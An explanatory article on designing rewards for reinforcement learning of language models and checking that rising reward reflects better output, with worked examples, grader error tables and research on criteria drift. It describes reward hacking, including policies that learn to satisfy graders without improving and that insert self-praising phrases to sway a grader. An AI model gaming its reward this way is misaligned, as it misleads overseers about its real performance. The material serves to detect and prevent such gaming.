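# Defining good output before training and checking that rising reward means better output

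## What training reward measures and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, once the model can already write. It suits tasks where nobody can write down the one right answer in advance but a person or a program can tell a better answer from a worse one. Because training reinforces whatever that person or program scores highly, the model may learn to produce something other than what the developers wanted.

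### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs from prompts. In each round, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each one. An update then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* summarizes this loop as "sample, grade, update". It is the guide to a service, now winding down, that let customers run the loop on their own tasks. The training reward is the number that training pushes up.

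*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of the update. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question (64 in the paper's own run). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

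For instance, four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 have an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3, so the best counts for about +1.7 and the worst for −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these values depend on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Training therefore still reinforces a poor answer if the grader scores the others lower.

### From what developers want to a single number

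Developers cannot give the policy the quality they have in mind, so they give it a number, which they produce in stages. They start from an idea of good output (the intended quality), write criteria to express it, choose a grader to apply the criteria, and combine the grader's verdicts into a reward. Something can go wrong at every stage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting reward as a lossy compression, because very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can earn the same score.

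Experts may disagree about what counts as good output. OpenAI advises customers to check whether qualified experts, working independently from the same instructions and information, arrive at the same answers. If they do not, the task may be too ambiguous to train on, and a grader can at best match the answers of some of the experts.

Criteria can be wrong even when everyone agrees on the aim. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues of three kinds of error: misweighting (the right qualities in the wrong proportions), ontological error (a measurable stand-in replaces the quality itself) and scope error (the measure covers only part of what it should). Even a grader that applied the criteria perfectly would not fix these errors, because the criteria themselves are wrong.

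The grader may also credit an answer with something it does not contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this verifier failure and distinguish it from flaws in the criteria. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking an answer or running tests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, class many of these rewards as imperfect stand-ins for output quality too. Checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and the tests that score computer code never cover every case.

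The arithmetic in the last stage also distorts the reward. OpenAI's *Graders*, a companion guide, gives the example of a model that must extract a person's name and email address. The reward is the average of the name and address scores, so an output with a perfect name and a wrong address earns 0.5, even though it is useless to a firm that wants to email the person. In the same service, if a model acting as grader replies with something other than a number, the score defaults to zero, however good the answer was.

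### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Errors of this kind matter more because the policy changes during training. A rough measure can rank ordinary outputs quite well, but training searches for outputs that score highly and tends to find ones the measure overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation of a language model moves the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the grader's own training data, where surface features such as an authoritative tone dominate the score.

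The resulting failure is called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they present as its first formal definition. It occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in, the proxy reward, leads to poor performance by the true reward. To identify when this is possible, they call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward.

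Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the proxy can lower the owner's total. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. Omissions become dangerous when their combined value exceeds that of something the proxy includes.

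Even a careful designer generally cannot meet this condition. Skalse and colleagues prove that when any policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two trivial cases: both rewards rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result is so broad partly because the definition of unhackability is demanding, and they concede that it is "arguably too strict". A hackable reward could lead training astray, but whether it does so in a given run is an empirical question.

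Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that if a definition rules out nearly every usable reward, it can't be used to identify the cases that matter. Their own definition starts from a base policy, which for a language model is the starting model. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars behave like human drivers. A policy trained on average speed made its autonomous cars block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars behind the blockage never arrived, and the true reward (the negative of total commute time) fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

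Under this definition, a policy that gains reward while quality stays the same is not reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any improvement in a measured objective that comes from exploiting omissions or artifacts rather than from a better outcome. The broader sense is more useful to developers, because they train a model to improve it, and unchanged quality is also a failure. It also doesn't require the model to be devious, since training can improve the measured qualities without improving the unmeasured ones.

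### Why a rising reward is weak evidence

Training reward can rise steadily without the outputs getting better, because each update is designed to raise it. Shang and colleagues study an idealised version of training in which the model's parameters always move in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The rate at which expected reward rises then equals the squared length of its gradient, which cannot be negative, so expected reward never falls. The derivation does not involve the true reward, so the result would hold even for a grader that only counted exclamation marks.

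Reward is noisy in real runs, but if it doesn't rise, the policy has learned little that its grader can detect. A rise is less informative, though it does show that the optimisation worked. If reward would rise about as readily whether or not the outputs improved, a rise is little evidence of whether they did.

Scoring a policy on new prompts can show whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it is exploiting a flaw in the grader. OpenAI's service reported average reward separately for the training prompts and a validation set, but the same graders computed both, so a policy that had found a flaw would exploit it on the validation prompts as well. The service also kept the three checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) with the highest validation reward. If those scores came from such a flaw, the service kept the copies that exploited it best. OpenAI warns customers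 that a model may score highly "without actually being correct" and tells them to inspect its behaviour before deployment.

Outputs can still improve when the grader makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues describe plots from earlier experiments in which true reward at first rises along with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Shang and colleagues show that some grading errors even help. A policy can stall around mediocre answers because it already produces them often, and a grader that wrongly marks those answers down steers it away from them. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, so how often this happens in practice is unclear. The reward curve doesn't show whether the grader is making mistakes or whether the outputs have got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues report runs in which a weak grader's reward kept rising after a stronger panel's scores had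 levelled off.

### Reading the reward against a separate score

An invented example shows what a second measurement adds. A shop trains a model to answer customer emails and wants replies that solve the customer's problem correctly. It writes four yes-or-no criteria: the reply greets the customer by name, acknowledges the problem, cites a shop policy and states a next step. A second language model checks each reply against the criteria, and the reward is the fraction of criteria met.

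The shop also keeps 200 emails out of training. Experienced support staff read the starting model's replies to them and mark whether each would settle the matter correctly, without seeing the four criteria or knowing which model wrote the reply. After training, they do the same for the new model's replies to the same emails, generated with the same settings. The average reward on these emails rose from 0.55 to 0.85, but the number of replies the staff marked correct fell from 124 (62%) to 108 (54%).

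The replies suggest why. One customer writes that her kettle failed after 40 days. The trained model greets her by name, apologizes for the trouble, cites the 30-day returns policy and tells her where to buy a replacement. This reply meets all four criteria but is wrong, because the shop's time limit does not apply to faulty goods. The starting model cited policies less often and was more likely to ask for a photograph and pass the claim on.

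Chance alone could account for the eight-point fall. With 200 replies on each side, and treating the two sets as independent, the sampling error on the difference is nearly ten points either way. But a real gain of more than about two points is unlikely, and the shop would have expected a much larger one from its reward curve.

The table sets out the possible combinations, with both changes running from the starting model to the trained one.

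| Training reward | Separate score | What it suggests | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The outputs improved in a way that both measures register. | That the improvement is the intended one. Both measures may favour the same irrelevant feature, such as length. |
| Up | Not up | The policy learned to satisfy the grader without getting better at the task. Reward hacking is the first thing to investigate. | That hacking occurred. The separate score may rest on too few outputs, sit near its ceiling or measure a different quality. |
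| Flat | Up | The outputs improved in a respect that the reward misses, or the reward was already near its maximum. | That training caused the improvement. Chance or a change in test settings could produce it. |
| Flat | Not up | The run taught the policy little. | That the model cannot learn the task. The grader may have given nearly every answer the same score, which leaves the update nothing to work with. |

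How useful the separate score is depends on how it differs from the reward. If the shop had used a stronger model to apply the same four criteria, it would have caught replies that the training grader credited by mistake. It would also have passed the kettle reply, which meets every criterion. To find that fault, somebody has to judge the reply without the list. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore run both comparisons, one with stronger graders on the same criteria and one with graders given no criteria. OpenAI recommends comparing the model grader's scores with those of human experts, because a policy that has hacked its grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts. Experts have blind spots too, so agreement between two measures means more when they have little reason to err in the same direction.

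Developers and researchers disagree about where the effort should go. Some see the criteria as the main source of trouble and want experts to write, test and settle them before training starts. Others think people discover what they want only by reading real outputs, so the criteria have to come from that reading. Where a program can check the answer, some would trust that reward and ask only that the gain carry over to tasks the model has not seen. Still others would keep at least one measure out of training, because once the policy trains against a score, a rise in that score is weak evidence of better output.

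## The case for fixing quality criteria before training

The shop could have found the fault in its reward before training. Its staff already knew that the 30-day limit does not apply to faulty goods. If one of them had written a reply that wrongly applied the limit to faulty goods and scored it against the four criteria, the shop would have seen a wrong answer earn full marks. The case for fixing criteria first rests on failures like this one, where people knew enough to prevent the failure but had not yet put that knowledge into the reward. On this view, a team should write down what counts as good output, test the criteria and the grader on existing outputs, and then leave both unchanged until the run ends.

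### What a team gains by deciding first

Writing criteria brings disagreements into the open. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to evaluations ("evals") from the company that makes the Claude models, notes that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how a system should handle unusual cases. A set of test cases with agreed verdicts resolves such differences. The set is harder to write later, because the team must then infer its standard of success from a system already in use. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that staff could often reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

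Fixing the criteria before training also stops a team from choosing, after the run, whichever measure makes the result look best. If training changed nothing and the team checks ten independent measures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" gain at the usual 5% level.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on medical and other questions, illustrates how thresholds set in advance can keep a small gain from being counted as a success. The researchers compared their own way of combining criteria into a reward with the usual weighted sum, while penalising the policy to varying degrees for moving away from the starting model. To count as a success, their method had to lead by at least 10 points on separate physician-written criteria under a weak penalty and by at least 5 under a strong one. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3. The researchers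 reported the miss and labelled a more favourable summary (a lead of 10 to 20 points wherever the policy still learned) as chosen after seeing the results.

Fixed criteria make scores from before and after training comparable. If the shop tightened its rubric halfway through, the starting model's 0.55 and the trained model's 0.85 would no longer measure the same thing. Even when a team scores every model with the same criteria, criteria written after a training run may favour the newer model. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) scored six OpenAI models against the same Model Spec, and compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They caution that some increase was expected because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

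A team needs to fix its criteria before the results come in only to avoid choosing criteria that flatter those results. Fixing them for one run at a time is enough, so the team can revise them between runs. The other benefits don't require this. A comparison between two models stays fair after a revision if the team has saved both models' outputs and scores them all again. Anthropic says evaluations help whenever a team writes them, and it developed its coding tool, Claude Code, through quick changes based on user feedback before adding evaluations.

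### From a broad idea to something a grader can apply

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a four-level framework from the social sciences for measuring abstract things such as ideology or democracy. A background concept is the broad collection of meanings people attach to a term. A systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. Measurement instruments are the guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules that apply the definition, and measurements are the numbers they produce.

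Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose which groups to consider and look to research for linguistic patterns that define such text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They then define a count for each pattern and a total that sums the counts. They wait until these definitions are settled before deciding who will annotate the outputs, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilot studies.

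Machine-learning researchers, they argue, often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers and gave them only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have decided differently. This makes it hard to know what the benchmark scores measure.

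The shop also went straight from "good customer service" to four yes-or-no checks without defining good service. It could, for example, have defined a good reply as one that gets a customer who follows it what the shop's terms entitle her to, without her having to write again. Support staff can dispute this definition without knowing anything about language models. Wallach and colleagues value separating the definition from the measurement because people with no technical background can then debate whether the team has defined the right thing, apart from whether its grader measures that thing.

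Wallach and colleagues also list kinds of evidence that a measure is valid, two of which suit a reward particularly well. Content validity means that the definition covers the important parts of the concept. In their example, members of the affected groups might point out that the patterns omit the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Discriminant validity means that the score differs from scores for things it is not meant to measure, such as mere hostility. If the shop's reward rose and fell with the length of the reply, it would lack discriminant validity. Wallach and colleagues expect a team to repeat the process, since cost and feasibility often force it to revise the definition, so the freeze comes after several drafts.

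### Writing the criteria for the shop's emails

The first step is to define the change that training should produce. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. Its example replaces "The model should classify sentiments well" with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses) of at least 0.85 on 10,000 held-out posts, a 5% improvement on the current baseline. The shop might aim to raise the share of replies that experienced staff mark correct from 62% to at least 72% on 200 held-out emails.

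The target is ten points because the test's sampling error is nearly ten points, and the shop could not distinguish a smaller gain from luck. If a five-point gain would be worth having, the shop needs about 720 emails to reduce the sampling error to five points. Even then, a true gain of exactly five points would measure above five only about half the time. Comparing the two models email by email usually reduces these numbers. Fifty emails are too few for a team that expects a modest gain from training, because the sampling error would be about 19 points. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 tasks make a great start, but its reason is that early changes to a system have large effects.

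The shop also lists what must not get worse. Anthropic extends its sentiment example with limits on toxic output, response time and the share of errors that do serious harm, and notes that a real team would have to define "serious". The shop's list might include promises of money it does not owe, the length of replies and the share of claims passed to staff. The last item matters because a model could get nearly all its replies marked correct by passing every claim to a person.

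The test emails need to cover cases on both sides of each rule. Anthropic's team learned this while testing web search in its chatbot. A team that tests only whether a model searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Similarly, if the shop tested only on claims about faulty goods, a model that accepted every claim would look perfect, so the shop also needs emails where the 30-day limit does apply.

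Each criterion should contain one requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases in which a training grader marked a criterion as met and a panel of stronger models unanimously disagreed. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Failures also need their own criteria, because a reward based only on desirable content doesn't fall when the model adds something harmful. One such criterion, drawn from the kettle reply, could penalize applying a policy to a case it doesn't cover.

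The shop then collects good, bad and borderline replies and has two experienced people judge them separately, because Anthropic and OpenAI both want experts to reach the same verdict independently. The borderline replies are the most instructive. One might accept the kettle claim but mention the 30-day limit "for your information". OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates hard prompts with pairs of answers, one compliant and one not. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant answer supplies the plan, while the non-compliant one begins with ethical objections.

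Guo and Wolfe used such examples to test their rubrics. For each of 596 prompts, they wrote hypothetical responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the rubric's verdicts. When the two disagreed, a reviewer worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. Checking the label matters because a team that always changes the rubric to match it will build labelling mistakes into the reward.

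Finally, the shop divides its emails into three sets. The first is for training. The second is for developing the rubric, and it is kept separate because staff will adjust the wording until the verdicts on those replies are right, which makes the rubric look better on them than on other replies. The third is the 200 test emails, and nobody changes the rubric based on the results from that set.

### Turning verdicts into a score

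The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues give, each criterion has a weight w, positive for something desirable and negative for a failure. The grader returns g = 1 if the criterion describes the answer and g = 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = [ Σ w·g over desirable criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over failures ] ÷ Σ |w| over all criteria.

An answer therefore earns points for what it gets right and for each failure it avoids, and its score lies between 0 and 1. The table applies a new rubric to two replies about the broken kettle. The trained model's reply cites the 30-day limit. The other reply acknowledges the problem, asks for a photograph and passes the claim on, but does not greet the customer by name.

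| Criterion | Weight | 30-day reply | Photograph reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the claim as the shop's terms require | +6 | No | Yes |
| Gives a next step the customer can take | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledges the problem | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Greets the customer by name | +1 | Yes | No |
| Applies a policy that does not cover the case | −6 | Yes | No |
| Promises something the shop does not offer | −4 | No | No |

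The weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 20. The 30-day reply gets 2 + 1 + 1 points for its good features and 4 for the failure it avoids, so it scores 8/20, or 0.40. The photograph reply gets 9 + 10 points, so it scores 19/20, or 0.95. Under the shop's original four criteria, the 30-day reply scored 1.00 despite being wrong, and the photograph reply would have scored 0.50.

The formula oddly gives a blank reply 10/20, more than the 30-day reply, because a blank reply commits neither failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids this with a variant that subtracts the weights of any failures, divides by the positive weights alone and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The blank reply then scores 0 and the photograph reply 0.90. The 30-day reply comes to (4 − 6)/10, which is raised to 0. Because every negative result becomes 0, the policy cannot learn which of those replies is the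 least harmful. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have to choose between the formulas in practice, because every weight in their training data was positive.

### Comparing the grader with trusted verdicts

A sound rubric still needs a grader that applies it correctly. To choose a grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidates check the starting model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions against every criterion. They compared each verdict with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The error columns show errors as a share of all verdicts.

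| Grader | Field | Agreed with panel | Credited, panel rejected | Rejected, panel credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

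A false positive occurs when the grader marks a criterion as met but the answer does not meet it. In science, GPT-4o-mini made more than four of these errors for every criterion it wrongly marked as unmet. In medicine, the false positive rate was 10.3%. A sample of 500 prompts had about 26 criteria each, so at that rate a typical answer would get credit for between two and three criteria it did not meet.

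Training makes a grader's false positives more common. Suppose the policy writes four replies to an email, each deserving a score of 0.40, but the grader credits one with a remedy it does not contain and scores it 0.70. GRPO, the update that compares each answer with the rest of its group, then gives that reply a value of +1.7 and the other three −0.6. The policy becomes more likely to write similar replies, so the grader makes the same mistake more often. False negatives become rarer, because the policy learns to avoid the replies that the grader wrongly marks down.

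The size of the mistake hardly matters in such a group, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A single unearned credit of 0.05 would also give the reply a value of +1.7. Anthropic advises teams to prefer many questions with slightly less reliable automated grading to a few hand-graded ones. This is good advice when the grading errors are random and average out, but when most of them run in one direction, adding questions only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong quantity.

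The trusted verdicts need checking as well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a score that gives passes and fails equal weight (macro-F1). The panel's members scored between 79 and 82, GPT-OSS-120B about 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores confirm that GPT-4o-mini was the weaker grader. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so its disagreements with the panel cannot all count as its errors. The experts are an imperfect standard too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that on a set of medical answers graded by many physicians, the average physician scored only 0.65 on a similar scale when compared with the others.

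An overall agreement rate can hide the error that matters most. If the shop's grader judged five of the six criteria perfectly and guessed on whether the claim was handled correctly, it would still agree with the staff about 92% of the time. The shop should therefore compare verdicts on each criterion separately and check the most heavily weighted criteria most carefully.

### Editing answers and watching the reward

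Even with an accurate grader, a weighted sum gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a medical rubric that rewards correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care the same as reminding them to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy may lack, while the reminder is easy to add, so the rubric creates no incentive to learn the decision first.

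A team can look for such incentives without training anything, by changing one thing in existing answers and scoring them again. The researchers did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale for the ordinary weighted sum and for their own design. Their design sorts the criteria into a few groups and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence naming something (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels the credit.

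| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing the answer, which changed nothing of substance, moved the score by about one point. Under the weighted sum, naming an item moved the score seven times as far, while deleting the answer's most important advice moved it no more than paraphrasing did. If the effects add, an answer that lost its key advice but gained a term would score more than six points higher than the original. Adding the needless test did not lower the score because no criterion forbade it.

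Adding failure clauses led to a large penalty for the needless test, which supports the recommendation to write failures down. The clauses had much less effect on the penalty for the missing advice, which was still only 2.2 points. A team that saw this result would know that its rubric needed more work before training, but it couldn't tell from the scores alone whether too few criteria depended on the advice or the grader inferred the advice from the rest of the answer.

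The incentive also depends on how people write the criteria. Naming an item raised the weighted-sum reward by 2.4 points in general dialogue and had no clear effect on creative and other writing. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine. The science criteria required steps such as deriving a threshold energy, which an answer cannot do just by mentioning the term.

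The same method can test a single criterion. The researchers considered adding one that required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The training grader marked it unmet on 54% of the unedited answers. That rose to 82% when they added terms from the rubric, but only to 57% when they deleted the answer's key sentence and 56% when they simply paraphrased the answer. Under this criterion, the grader penalized padding but barely responded to missing advice. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the "unmet" verdicts on unedited answers and found about half of them unwarranted.

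The shop can calculate in advance how much each edit should change the score. Under the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues, removing the correct handling of the claim from a good reply should lower its score by 30 points out of 100, and adding the customer's name should raise it by 5. If the actual changes are very different, the grader is not applying the criteria as written.

### Checking that the score has room to rise

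The starting model's answers to the same prompt also need to earn different rewards, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all score the same.

With a pass-or-fail reward, all the answers in a group often get the same result when success is very rare or very common. If each answer passes with probability p, the chance of this in a group of eight is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% at a pass rate of 50%, but 92% at a pass rate of 1% or 99%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a variant that merged the whole medical checklist into a single item, and about two thirds of the groups then received identical rewards.

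An average over all prompts can hide the problem. A starting score of 0.5 could mean that the model passes half the time on every prompt, or that it always passes on half of the prompts and always fails on the rest. In the second case, no group of replies to the same prompt contains a difference to learn from. The shop should therefore sample several replies to each email and check how much the scores vary within each set.

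When a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task, according to Anthropic. In one example, the model was told to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be solved. Faulty tests can also lower a score without reducing it to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after Anthropic fixed the errors and ran it in a less restrictive set-up.

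At the other end, if a model already passes everything, evaluation can detect a decline but not an improvement. Training near the maximum score is also risky with graded rewards, because when nearly all answers deserve full marks, many of the remaining differences in score may be grading errors. Dividing by the small spread in scores then turns those errors into full-sized updates.

### Outputs that training has yet to produce

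All of these checks rely on existing outputs. The 92% agreement rate measures how well GPT-OSS-120B graded the starting model's answers. Training then moves the policy towards answers that the starting model rarely or never wrote. In the runs that Mahmoud and colleagues graded with GPT-4o-mini, a growing share of the newly earned credits was undeserved.

The editing test covers a little more, because a team can write answers that its model does not yet produce. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* based its edits on what trained policies do, and a team preparing its first run has to guess what its policy will do. The team can borrow from published failures such as padding and name-dropping, but it will still miss failures peculiar to its own task.

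Fixed criteria can also lower the score of an output that is better than anything the team foresaw. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the written criteria because it used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had expected. OpenAI has invested in a written specification but does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Grading real outputs also changes what people want from them (criteria drift), and a team that has frozen its rubric must wait until the next version to apply what it learned.

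## The case for drawing criteria from the model's outputs

Preparation helps a team write down what its members already know, such as the rule that a 30-day limit does not cover faulty goods. It helps less with questions they have never considered. Suppose a model has to list the well-known people and companies in a tweet that mentions Nike only as "#Nike". Few people have an opinion on whether the list should include Nike until they see such a case, and then sensible people may disagree. On this view, any definition of good output leaves many such questions open, and nobody can list them in advance. A team should therefore read its model's outputs, build criteria from what it finds, and expect to revise them as the outputs change.

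### How grading changes the criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, ran into the Nike question while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people who write prompts check the results automatically. GPT-4 reads the user's prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for a model acting as grader. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with those marks.

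Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. In their task, GPT-3.5-Turbo was to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading outputs and explaining what was wrong with the bad ones. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift".

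The same five participants showed both forms of drift, adding criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require this only of most. One participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only one of them.

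Drift in the criteria also makes earlier grades unreliable. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with previous grades. A team that changes its criteria has to regrade some old outputs, or its trusted grades will mix two standards.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. Their study is too small and too short to establish this. The participants were volunteers working on a task someone else had designed, and none of them had first spent days defining a good answer with colleagues. Their criteria might have changed less if they had. The researchers doubt that more time would have stopped the changes, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour. They point to teachers, who revise marking schemes as they discover common errors, and to courts, where new cases keep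 raising new questions. These comparisons make it plausible that criteria would keep changing, but the researchers did not follow anyone long enough to observe it. The study also concerned prompt design, so nobody trained a model on the criteria.

### Learning what matters or fitting the examples

The participants who changed "all" proper nouns to "most" may have realized that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit a mediocre model. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such services, and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three tasks from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three answers to each task.

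The experts supplied much of their specialist knowledge before seeing any answers. Given a prompt about breakfast cereals, for example, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. But they wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read the answers, when they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Reading outputs seems to have drawn their attention to a quality they cared about but had taken for granted.

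Other additions were closer to descriptions of the answers. After seeing an answer that began by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian required the verdict to come "right away". Criteria from all three groups became more alike as people and models picked out features already in the answers. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this was genuine drift and how much was overfitting, meaning that the criteria suited these answers but would not apply well to others. Their study can't separate the two. It also had no group that spent the extra time thinking without seeing answers, so time alone may explain some of the additions.

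The language models were the least critical of the outputs, mostly turning what was present into requirements, whereas people added criteria when something was missing or wrong. In one case, a model's criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term "glycemic index" left out. If a team lets a model write criteria from flawed answers, the criteria can end up requiring those flaws.

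A team can check a revised criterion for overfitting by applying it to outputs that nobody read while writing it, preferably from several models. If experts agree with the resulting judgments, the criterion probably captures something they want. After watching 15 practitioners refine criteria, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recommend in *EvalAssist* that people be shown varied tasks so that their criteria do not become too specific. Szymanski and colleagues propose that experts write criteria before they see any outputs and return later to look for errors and omissions. This leaves a record of what the experts wanted before the model could influence them, so the team can ask for a reason whenever someone lowers a standard.

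### Adding criteria at every training step

The argument for revising criteria gets stronger during training, because the policy keeps producing outputs that nobody has read before. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which policies learned to praise their own answers. A phrase such as "The following advice is the most relevant" often led the grader to judge the advice relevant. A team that had read only the starting model's answers might not have thought to forbid this.

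Their method adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, lists the differences that the existing rubric misses and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight criteria remain after duplicates are merged. These are added to the human-written rubric for that prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers against the full list before the policy is updated.

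Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a short proof. Let g be the direction in which the update would move the policy if the reward included every true criterion, let g′ be the direction under the current rubric, and let W be the total weight of the criteria that the rubric lacks. Then

‖g − g′‖ ≤ W · √E‖∇ log π‖²

The square-root term measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and it does not depend on the rubric. Adding missing criteria reduces W, which tightens the limit on how far the update can deviate from the correct one. The proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric is correct and has the right weight, so it does not cover the harm done by adding a wrong criterion.

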